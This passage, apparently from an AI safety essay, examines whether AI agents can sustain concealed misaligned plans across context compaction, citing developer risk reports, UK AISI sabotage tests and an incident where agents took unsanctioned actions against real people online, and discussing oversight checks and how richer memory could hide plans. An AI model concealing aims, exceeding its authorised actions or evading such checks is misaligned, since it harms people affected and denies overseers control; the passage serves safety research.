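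| What keeps the plan on course | The owner's plan for the shop | The agent's secret plan |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the aim | The owner and the harness can repeat it | The agent must repeat it or work it out again |
| Correcting mistakes | The owner, suppliers and bank can supply information | Asking for help may expose the plan |
| Keeping copies | Extra copies cost little | Every copy is another chance of discovery |
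| Saving progress | Anyone working on the shop can inspect it | The agent must find it and the owner must not |

In the repair formula, a secret plan should have a lower repair rate than an assigned plan kept by the same agent, so it should decay faster unless its aim comes from the weights. This is an inference from how agents work, since the goal-drift experiments did not ask agents to conceal anything.

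Direct evidence of lasting concealed aims is scarce. In its pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) was "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. According to METR's (2026) review, Anthropic claimed in its later report on Claude Opus 4.6 that such goals were relatively unlikely in any model trained with its current methods. Anthropic also did not believe that Claude Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals, although it had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, had seen earlier versions actively conceal what they were doing.

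These are a developer's judgements about its own models, and they rely partly on tests before release, which might miss an aim that emerges only during use. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* warns that training an aligned model would not necessarily prevent this, and predicts that the problem will get more attention as long-term memory becomes more common.

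In outside testing, UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage of safety research by any of the models. It also gave models a history in which an attempt at sabotage had already begun, and said the results of that test "warrant close attention". A model that would not start a harmful plan may still continue one it finds in its record.

In a real incident, an unwanted course of action lasted beyond a single context window. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of agents' hacking skills. It found that in 10 of 122 runs of the same challenge, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet. According to *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals*, one agent's misaligned goals persisted through several compactions, and the summaries may have carried false assumptions forward.

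The agents' effort survived several compactions, which is evidence that a decaying record doesn't strongly limit long-run plans. But people had given the agents the security challenge they were trying to solve, so the incident is closer to an assigned project pursued by forbidden means than to a secret plan lasting for weeks. The post lists how many compactions a misaligned aim can survive as a question for future experiments.

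### Better memory helps both kinds of plan

Menon and colleagues note that agents' inability to pursue goals steadily over long contexts currently limits the risk from deception. Agents that resist drift would not have that limitation, and might also be harder to correct. The same is true of agents with better records, since a compactor that preserves every detail of the Alder contract could also preserve every lie the agent told the owner.

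Some improvements help the assigned project more than a plan the agent is hiding. Pinning the owner's rules preserves them without preserving the agent's private notes. Checks against bank records can correct honest mistakes and expose hidden transfers. An independent reviewer can do both, as long as it doesn't simply accept the agent's mistaken or misleading account.

An owner can read and delete a text file, and a second model can search thousands of such files for signs of a hidden aim. Redwood Research expects developers to give agents more ways to retain information, including memory stored as lists of numbers and models that keep learning during use. Those methods might preserve a plan better than written notes and make it much harder for others to read.
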